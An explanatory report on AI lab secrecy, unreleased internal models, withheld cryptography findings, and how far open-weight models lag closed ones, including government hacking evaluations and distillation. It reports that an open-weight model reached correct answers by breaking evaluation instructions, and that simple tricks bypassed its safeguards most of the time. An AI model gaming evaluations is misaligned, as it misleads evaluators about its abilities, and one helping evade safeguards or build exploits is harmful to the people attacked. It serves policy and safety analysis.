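AI companies use some models without announcing them. Anthropic acknowledged one in August 2026, in one of its regular reports on the risks from its models. It called the model "Model 2" and said that it outperformed Mythos 5, according to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5 was then the strongest model the company had announced, and only vetted users could use it.

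By late November, the gap between the labs' released and unreleased models seems to have become wide. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people who knew of discussions inside the two companies. According to *消息称OpenAI与Anthropic员工警告* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same reporting, both companies have models far stronger than any they have released and have trouble establishing that these are safe enough for the public. Some staff reportedly want to keep future frontier models inside the company for good, and others want to stop training new ones.

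Anonymous employees can exaggerate, and they may be their company's most worried staff, but the companies have also published results that no public model had produced. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. Anyone with the training can check a proof without trusting the company that announced it.

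These results are weaker evidence about the size of the gap. A developer can let a model work on one famous problem for far longer than any customer would pay for, so some of the difference may come from extra inference rather than a better model. Mathematical answers are also unusually easy for a computer to check, which makes it easier to train a model on mathematics. A system that is far ahead in mathematics could therefore be only slightly ahead at drafting a contract.

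The few dates on record show no clear trend in how long companies use a model before releasing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. The wait for the Mythos class was 15 weeks, counted from the first wide use inside the company, which comes somewhat later than the end of the main training run. For Gemini 4 Carbon, only the final 13 days of the wait are public. Because Model 2 is a code name, it is hard for outsiders to tell which later product, if any, it became.

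The gap in ability between the labs' models and the public's can grow even if the wait for public release stays the same number of months. If AI speeds up the companies' own research, as it has begun to, four months in 2026 will bring more progress than four months did in 2023. The public could then be further behind the labs than it was in GPT-4's time, even if no company decided to wait longer.

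Companies have sound safety reasons not to sell a model they can't control. Before Anthropic let its staff use Mythos Preview widely, it spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's systems, the first time it had done such a check. But keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove the risk. Unreleased models were involved in several serious security incidents, including a break-in at the model-hosting site Hugging Face, according to IT之家. A company worried only about safety would restrict its own use as well as the public's.

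Labs also have strong commercial reasons to hold models back. A model that writes good code and runs experiments can help the company build its successor, and rivals can't train their own models on its outputs if they have no access to it. Serving a very large model to the public would also take chips away from research. Outsiders can't tell these motives from caution, because in each case the company says little and releases nothing.

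Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a law that would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, after training a model before using it to develop a more capable one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the interviewer and essayist Dwarkesh Patel (2026) supports the idea but proposes that the company should have to offer the model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build the next one. Patel thinks wide use would help developers find and correct dangerous behaviour. But his amendment would press companies either to release models their own employees think are unsafe or to stop building on them. It would at least discourage companies from keeping a model secret for commercial reasons alone.

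### What the companies no longer publish about their methods

Anthropic has not disclosed the number of weights, network design, training data or training methods for Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Nobody outside Anthropic can therefore copy these models' settings the way Meta could copy most of GPT-3's from OpenAI's paper.

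The system card for Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages. Nearly all of them cover how the model behaves, what it can do and what could go wrong, so readers can learn a great deal about whether to trust it. Less than a page describes its training data. Anthropic lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It also says it removed duplicates and filtered the material, and explains how website owners can block its web crawler. It gives no quantities and doesn't name the datasets, so readers can learn almost nothing from the card about how to build such a model.

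The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers made the test harder and added companies they had not scored before. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their compute and how people use their models. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

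Labs are also publishing fewer research papers, or publishing them later. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back for six months any generative AI paper it considered strategically important, and to require more approvals before researchers could publish. Earlier papers had helped competitors. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built GPT-2 and GPT-3 on it.

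A six-month delay is valuable. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated that from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the compute a language model needs about every eight months. If that rate still holds, a developer whose methods were six months out of date would need nearly 70% more compute for the same result, which is a great deal of money when a training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

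OpenAI cited competition and safety when it left these details out of its GPT-4 report in 2023. The safety argument is that a published method helps everyone, including developers who will add no safeguards, and that nobody can withdraw it afterwards. This is reasonable for some training techniques, but it explains much less about why a company won't say what data it used or how much computing it bought. Developers also face lawsuits over training data from authors and publishers, and a list of sources could help those suing.

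Commercial interest therefore seems the better explanation for most of this secrecy. The companies linked the delays of Fable 5 and Gemini 4 Carbon to unfinished work on safeguards, and ended the delays when that work was done. They have usually set no such condition, and no date, for disclosing their methods. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose nearly everything and still sell its models, though IBM doesn't compete at the frontier and has fewer secrets that rivals would want.

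### Weaknesses in encryption

In 2026 the labs also began to withhold things their models had discovered. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, passwords and payments private. The companies did not name the affected algorithms. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public and said they don't affect the American government's new "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers.

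The companies had already told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted internal access to the findings and said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

Because of that last decision, outsiders can't say exactly how long the secret lasted. The companies said only "recent months". VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the government and the labs had been discussing the subject privately since the summer, which suggests that the public waited several months to learn that anything existed. The details were still secret in the second week of December.

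Anthropic has published other cryptographic results in full. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes two attacks that its researchers developed with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. At the end of November, the company published papers on lattices, the type of mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards, but those results did not break the standards. Anthropic has therefore published attacks that put nobody at immediate risk and held back a finding about cryptography that people depend on now, as one would expect if safety were the main consideration.

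Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker, wait for a fix and then publish. A mathematical weakness in a cryptographic algorithm takes much longer to deal with, because every bank, website and phone company that uses the algorithm has to switch to another. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had planned. Most organisations will probably take longer, and publishing the weakness before they have switched would help attackers more than defenders.

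Secrecy about the algorithms also caused problems. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes a week of increasingly alarming rumours, including one that someone had completely broken RSA, one of the oldest and most widely used methods of encryption. Neither the companies nor the government had said whether the findings break an algorithm or only cast doubt on the assumptions behind it. According to VandeHei, the labs had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. Organisations can still follow the official advice and move to the post-quantum standards without knowing more, but it is harder for them to decide which systems to move first.

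The government may have wanted the labs to go further and pause the research itself. On 3 December the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency responsible for breaking codes and protecting secret government networks, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Any further work was to be left to a small team in close contact with the agency, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei also reported a request to pause, but could not establish whether every company had complied. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. No public document settles which account is right.

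Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause. They argued in their joint statement that they need to test what their models can do before release, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They have a commercial interest in that position, because a ban on one kind of research could lead to bans on others. They could also benefit from hiding their methods, since a rival could use them to get more out of its own models, but it is harder to see how they would profit from hiding the names of the algorithms.

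How much time the secrecy gains depends mostly on people outside the two companies. The two companies discovered weaknesses independently, within a few months of each other, and Google had told the government of similar though lesser progress, according to VandeHei. Some intelligence officials reportedly fear that China will steal the work, but a Chinese laboratory with a strong enough model may be able to make the same discovery itself.

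## How far behind are the models anyone can download?

By most estimates from 2026, the best open-weight models are four to eight months behind the best closed models on sale, though individual results range from about two months to ten. People who defend computer networks have about that long to prepare before anyone can download a model with the hacking abilities of today's closed models but without their safeguards.

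### From a test score to a number of months

The simplest way to measure the gap is to find the first closed model that scored at least as high as an open-weight model on the same test, and count the days between their releases. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI gives it 151.60 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The first closed model to reach that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.45 and came out on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 was therefore 153 days, or about five months, behind.

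The ECI combines many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, into one scale. No model has been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch uses the available scores to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. This lets Epoch compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

A lag measured on release day soon goes out of date, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. By 28 May 2026, Kimi K2.6 was more than six months behind Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch allows for this by repeating the comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May and averaging the results.

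Epoch's rule for catching up is lenient. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats an older closed model in at least 5% of recalculations. By that rule, the average lag in early 2026 was four months. If the open-weight model must actually have the higher score, as in the Kimi K2.6 example, the average lag was six months.

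The gap in points doesn't depend on this choice. Over the same five months, the best closed model led the best open-weight one by an average of 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months, so four months is a low estimate even on Epoch's own data.

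In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months and about 7 points. That average goes back to January 2023, so it mostly describes older models. The two estimates don't show that open-weight models fell further behind over the winter, because the difference between three months and four is too small and the periods they cover are too different.

### Two months behind on one test, eight on another

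DeepSeek V4 Pro came out on 24 April 2026, and testers disagreed widely about how far behind the frontier it was. On Artificial Analysis' main index, it matched Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was 2.2 months older. That is the smallest gap in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which analyzed the 23 open-weight models that each set a new record for open-weight models. A week after the release, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it was five months behind on short hacking tasks and seven months or more behind on a long one.

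Some of this disagreement probably comes from public benchmarks. Their questions may end up in a model's training data, and a developer can also train the model on very similar tasks. Both raise the model's score more than its general ability. Closed developers can do this too, but open-weight developers seem to do it more.

In spring 2026, analysts tried to measure the effect by separating 17 benchmarks into nine public tests and eight whose questions were meant to be private. For each test, they set a series of target scores, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time from when the first closed model reached each target to when the first open-weight model did. This gave about 110 measurements. The recent lag was four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones.

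The longer figure may be somewhat too high. People who run private tests often avoid a Chinese developer's own service because using it would reveal the questions. They rent the model from another company instead, where a software fault or poor settings can lower its score unnoticed. Some of the private tests were also not fully private. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and that access could have helped closed models reach some targets early. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a four-month difference, but nobody has measured them well.

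Everyday use gives some further evidence that benchmark scores overstate how good open-weight models are. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) compared models for the research firm SemiAnalysis on tests of coding, research and office work. They wrote that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 may score higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their combined measure, but that they still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic had built around it, which a benchmark doesn't cover. One firm's preference is weak evidence, though it carries some weight because the same people designed the comparison.

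These estimates compare downloadable models only with those that companies sell access to. The lag behind the best models in existence is longer, because companies keep stronger models to themselves.

### Short hacking tasks and long attacks

AISI's study deserves a closer look because it tested short and long tasks separately and also compared costs. For the short tasks, it used 70 problems in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and breaking codes. It sorted them by the experience that a person would need:

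| Level | Typical experience in security | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Little, but a technical background | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both released in February. It was therefore four months behind.

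The long task was an attack on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The network has about 20 computers in four sections, and an attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. No one watches the network for intruders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms, so success doesn't mean a model could break into a well-defended company.

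GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the results from the short tasks because it has only a few simulated networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

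A long task might separate models that look similar on short ones, because small weaknesses add up over many steps. A model that completes each step 99% of the time will finish 32 steps in a row about 72% of the time. At 95% per step, the chance falls to about 19%. Real models can go back and correct mistakes, so the difference is usually smaller than this.

The open-weight models were much cheaper. AISI compared each one with the closed model it roughly matched on the short tasks, using the developers' advertised prices and counting only tasks that both models solved every time.

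| Open-weight model | Closed model | Cost per short task | Cost of a 100-million-token network attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $6.12 against $15.17 | $46 against $85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | $0.28 against $12.50 | $1.19 against $85 |

For the price of one attack with Opus 4.5, someone could run about 70 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The extra attempts help an attacker when success depends partly on luck, since one good run out of 70 may be enough, but they don't help with a step the model can't do at all. DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't get as far into the network as a closed model seven months older.

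AISI concluded from the short and long tasks together that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The older figures come from internal tests, so outsiders can't examine the comparison in the same detail. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

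CAISI (2026) also tested GLM-5.2 and reached a similar result. It rated the model level with Opus 4.6 in hacking, a lag of about four months, and level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 in overall ability, a lag of about six months. The agreement on hacking is reassuring because the two institutes ran their own tests. Still, CAISI's full assessment judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in hacking than the strongest closed American models.

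UK AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together in July, shortly before Moonshot AI was due to publish the weights. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times.

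Kimi K3 did worse at building exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to carry out an attack. The test used 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. An attacker's ultimate aim is to run any program they like on the victim's computer. The best American models achieved this with an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 with none. UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the American models' safeguards to find out what the models could do, so ordinary customers would have got less help.

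### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

The July results did not settle how soon an open-weight model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general sale in April. AISI warned that its estimate could not predict this, because Mythos Preview was one of the largest jumps it had ever seen. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's researchers expected models of that level to be widely available in six to twelve months. The researchers were most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to turn a flaw into a small foothold, such as a way to read memory it shouldn't, and then combine several footholds into a complete attack.

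Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. According to KrASIA, one of Z.ai's founders said the gains came from further post-training of the same 743-billion-weight base model.

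On 29 September, researchers at Anthropic reported that models similar to Mythos Preview had "now arrived". Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, could build complete exploits without human help, and that simple tricks got round its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The comparison with Mythos Preview seems to have become a little stronger as others repeated it. The security journalist Abdullahi (2026) described GLM-5.3 as close to Mythos Preview in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China called its level "comparable" in a joint report.

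The lag depends on the starting date. If Z.ai kept to its two-week schedule, anyone could download GLM-5.3 from about 28 August. That is six months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview widely, less than five months after the company announced it, and less than three months after Fable 5, a model of the same class, went on sale. But Fable 5 redirects requests that look like hacking to a weaker model, so an ordinary customer who wanted to build exploits could get more help from GLM-5.3 than from anything Anthropic would sell them.

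Anthropic sells closed models, and a report that a free Chinese rival is dangerous could lead to rules that help its business. But the company gains little from telling customers that a free model has nearly caught up with one it considered too dangerous to sell.

Independent tests partly support Anthropic. CAISI had already concluded on 17 September that GLM-5.3 was the open-weight model most capable of hacking. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test with Firefox, whose developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from these fixes and built attacks that needed only one click from the victim. It did this for six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. This is a serious ability, but a published fix shows where the flaw is, and Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws without that help.

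Other results are less impressive. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multistage attacks, but in a separate evaluation it reached some correct answers by breaking the instructions, so checking only the answers would overstate its ability (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier on its index of hacking ability, which combines several tests. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release, the best closed models were at that level in January or February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

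These findings can all be true, because building an exploit is only one part of hacking. GLM-5.3 may have nearly caught up in that part while remaining further behind in others. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner overstated the evidence when they wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month lag "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. A lag of five months in one skill and six or seven in the whole field is close to what most people had assumed. But the committees were right that a lag of this length offers little safety. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview to give defenders time to make repairs, and they had less than five months before a model with much of the same ability was due to become free to download.

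### Is the gap closing?

The measurements don't agree on a direction. The table lists them by date, with lags in months.

| Who measured it | Published | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | ECI, average since January 2023 | 3 |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Spring 2026 | Public tests | 4–6 |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Spring 2026 | Private tests | 8–10 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall ability | About 8 |
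| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI, average since January 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, short and long tasks | 4–7 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall ability | About 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Coding, research and office work | 4.8–6 |
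| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly, judged from photos | About 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking index | 6–7 |

AISI's tests suggest the gap is shrinking, at least in hacking. But the analysis of 17 benchmarks suggests it has grown since around January 2025, when it was smallest. yaroslavvb found that the lag in the Artificial Analysis scores peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024 and has since fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months.

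The last two results put the smallest and largest gaps only a few weeks apart because DeepSeek released two important models that winter. DeepSeek V3 came out on 26 December 2024 and only matched Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024. On 20 January 2025 the company released R1, which matched several scores that OpenAI's o1-preview had first reached about four months earlier. o1-preview was the first widely available model trained to reason at length before it answered. A trend line that starts at V3 shows open-weight models catching up, but starting it at R1 may show them falling behind.

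Cloutier and colleagues think the gap opens and closes in cycles. A leading company finds a new way to make models more useful and moves ahead. Other developers then work out what it did and copy it, which closes the gap until the next advance. They divide the history of language models into three of these cycles and argue that the time needed to match the first closed model has roughly halved from each to the next. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI put on sale in March 2023, kept its lead over open-weight models until July 2024. An updated version of R1 overtook o1-preview after 8.5 months. Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the first reliable model for long tasks with software tools, after 4.8 months.

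The cycles fit the record better than a steady trend does. The halving is much less certain, because there are only three periods and the result depends on which model starts each one. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open-weight models took six months to match it. If the period started with GPT-5.2 instead, the lag would have fallen from 8.5 months to six, which is much less than a halving. Matching the first model of a period is also a poor measure of how far open-weight models are behind the current leader. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored nearly 8 points higher on the ECI.

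The evidence suggests that the lag in 2026 has mostly been between four and eight months, with no clear trend. It tends to be nearer four months on short tasks and public tests, and nearer eight on long tasks and private tests. The latest estimates here are from October, before Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, so they may already be out of date.

All these figures also give only the age of closed models that open-weight models have already matched. The wait for an open-weight model to match today's best closed model could be longer or shorter. Anthropic's researchers knew Mythos Preview as well as anyone did, and even their shortest estimate, made in May, was about three months too long.

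The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Before reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top ECI score rose by about 6 points a year, so a model four months behind was about 2 points worse. At the more recent rate of 14 points a year, it would be almost 5 points worse.

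## How do rivals catch up with labs that keep their methods secret?

Open-weight models were mostly four to eight months behind the frontier in 2026, although the leading labs publish neither their weights nor most of their methods. Many of the companies that build open-weight models are Chinese and have far less compute than the leading labs. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined.

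In its April essay, Epoch AI considered three ways a company with less compute might keep up: inventing better methods, rebuilding the leader's methods, and training on the outputs of the leader's models. It asked whether each one helps the follower more than the leader, because if both can use a method equally well, the leader keeps its tenfold advantage.

### Inventing better methods

A follower can overtake the leader only by inventing something, since copying can at best bring it level. DeepSeek has shown that a company with less compute can invent useful methods. One of them, multi-head latent attention, reduces the memory needed to run a model by compressing what it stores about the text so far. Another, called GRPO, reduces the compute needed for post-training. The model answers the same question several times and the training code compares the answers with each other, so a second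 large model isn't needed to estimate how good each answer is.

A company short of compute also has a reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it. A leading lab may stick to methods it trusts, because its training runs cost many times more and it loses more when an untested design fails.

Most of the compute at AI companies goes to experiments, so a company with ten times as much compute can test more ideas. It can also check whether ideas that work in small models still work in large ones, as often they don't. Some inventions, including the transformer, save a larger share of compute as models grow, so they help the richest companies most. Those companies also pay researchers more. According to Epoch AI, a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The gap is still about twofold after adjusting for the cost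 of living.

Google and OpenAI produced the transformer, the first reasoning models and much of the work on how performance improves with compute. They may not have needed all their compute for this, but the record gives little reason to expect poorer companies to invent faster. Secrecy also puts followers at a disadvantage, because OpenAI can read DeepSeek's papers but doesn't publish most of its own research.

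In the July 2026 podcast *Open models recap*, Brand and Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, were more impressed by the Chinese companies. Lambert had expected them to fall further behind as training became more expensive, but thought the opposite was happening. He suspected that they get more out of each dollar, possibly because pay is lower or their engineers are better trained for this work. They also have fewer customers to serve, which leaves more of their chips free for training. An engineer who works on Moonshot AI's Kimi models gave Lambert a simpler explanation, that catching up costs less than pushing the frontier forward.

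### Rebuilding the leader's methods

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, keeping the training details secret and hiding most of the model's reasoning from users. But it announced that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training code rewards good answers. It also showed that the model's scores kept rising with more of this training and when the model spent longer reasoning before answering. Other companies soon had their own reasoning models.

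| Model | Developer | Released | Time after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | November 2024 | 10 weeks |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | November 2024 | 11 weeks |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | December 2024 | 14 weeks |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 19 weeks |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 24 weeks |

Release dates are only a rough guide to when each company learned the method. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had rebuilt it about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, although Anthropic was the last company in the table to release a model. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before anyone else heard of it, so its head start was longer than the table shows.

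Some followers seem to have used much less computation. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took 4×10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many. Epoch assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and added relatively little training. If so, most of the difference comes from the models that R1 and o1 were built on, and it doesn't show that DeepSeek found a way to teach reasoning with less computation.

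An announcement like OpenAI's helps rivals by showing that a solution exists. Without that proof, a team whose experiment fails can't tell whether the idea is wrong or they made a mistake, and at some point the company will move its chips to a safer project. Once another lab has succeeded, the team has good reason to keep looking. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which several runners managed soon after Roger Bannister first did it in 1954. News of GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 had encouraged rivals in the same way.

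Rivals also learned from OpenAI's announcement roughly which methods to try. DeepSeek got good results by giving its model problems with answers that a program could check, and rewarding it mainly for correct answers. It tried two more complicated approaches and abandoned them. DeepSeek published all this with R1, so later developers could also skip the approaches that had failed.

Rivals can also learn from the people they hire. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for the French company Mistral can't lawfully take the code, but will remember which experiments failed, something companies rarely publish. Suppliers may also spread know-how. AI companies buy training problems and simulated workplaces in which models practise, and Lambert and Brand think Chinese labs can save money by buying the same material later at a discount. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China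 found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models.

Published papers and hiring help followers, but probably not ten times more than they help leaders. Leading labs also read the papers, and they hire researchers away from universities and smaller companies. A follower that learned a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep making progress during that time. MiniMax and Z.ai still use more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not let them skip experiments.

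Reasoning models may also have been unusually easy to rebuild. OpenAI could describe the main idea in a few sentences, and that idea improved scores a great deal. Much of the other progress in AI comes from many small improvements to data and training, and a rival learns almost nothing from hearing that a lab has cleaned its data better.

### How distillation works

Distillation lets a follower get some of a model's abilities without knowing how anyone built it. Researchers call the follower's model the student and the stronger model the teacher. A typical project goes like this:

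1. The developer picks a skill, such as repairing software, and collects thousands or millions of problems that call for it.
2. It sends the problems to the teacher and saves the answers, together with the teacher's reasoning if it can get it.
3. It throws out wrong, repeated or badly written answers. A program can check some of them, and a strong model can judge others.
4. It fine-tunes the student on the remaining pairs of problems and answers. The training code adjusts the student's weights so that each token of the teacher's answer becomes more likely.
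5. It usually continues with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts new problems on its own.

The fine-tuning makes the reinforcement learning more productive. A model that can't solve any of its practice problems earns no rewards and learns nothing from them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the American security research organisation CNAS, explains that a student model already trained by a good teacher model solves more of the problems and so has more successes to learn from.

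Researchers originally used "distillation" to mean training the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token, which are more informative than the teacher's answers alone. If the teacher gave one word a 60% probability and another 30%, the student was trained on both figures. A customer who buys answers usually sees only the words the teacher produced, while anyone with the teacher's weights can calculate all the probabilities.

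A small distillation project needs few examples. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes one from November 2024, two months after o1-preview came out. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

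Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, helps followers more than the leader because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Leaders distil their large models into cheaper ones, but this doesn't make their best model more capable. Followers also save compute because the stronger model's owner runs the hardware that generates the training data.

### Why the saving is several-fold and not tenfold

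DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on examples from R1 to test how much of R1's ability they could acquire. AIME and MATH are sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
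| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student is about a twentieth the size of R1, which has 671 billion weights in total. That makes it much easier to store, but it needs almost as much computing per token as R1. The smallest student still does well on MATH, but its GPQA score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A small model seems able to learn a method for solving familiar problems but has little room for scientific facts.

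DeepSeek used about 800,000 written examples and described ordinary fine-tuning on text, so someone buying answers through an API could do much the same. A note in Epoch AI's essay contradicts DeepSeek's description, saying the experiment used R1's token probabilities, which would make it less relevant to API customers.

Epoch AI compared the student models with models trained in the usual way. Without a teacher model, a developer would need several times as much pre-training compute to match the students on GPQA, and at least a hundred times as much to match them on MATH. The savings differ so much between the two tests that neither figure is a reliable estimate of how much compute the method saves in general.

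Distillation seems to save less on wider abilities, though there is little evidence. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one of the techniques used, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving in data. OpenAI probably distils its "mini" models from larger ones, and their speed suggests they may have several times fewer weights. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5's answers to GPT-5-mini's only about 56% of the time, but the small models do noticeably worse on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge.

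From all this, Epoch AI's author guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. If distillation cut the compute needed by a factor of four, for example, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would do about as well as one with 40%. The author calls this a weak guess, and the figures behind it measure different things, since one counts training data and another counts weights.

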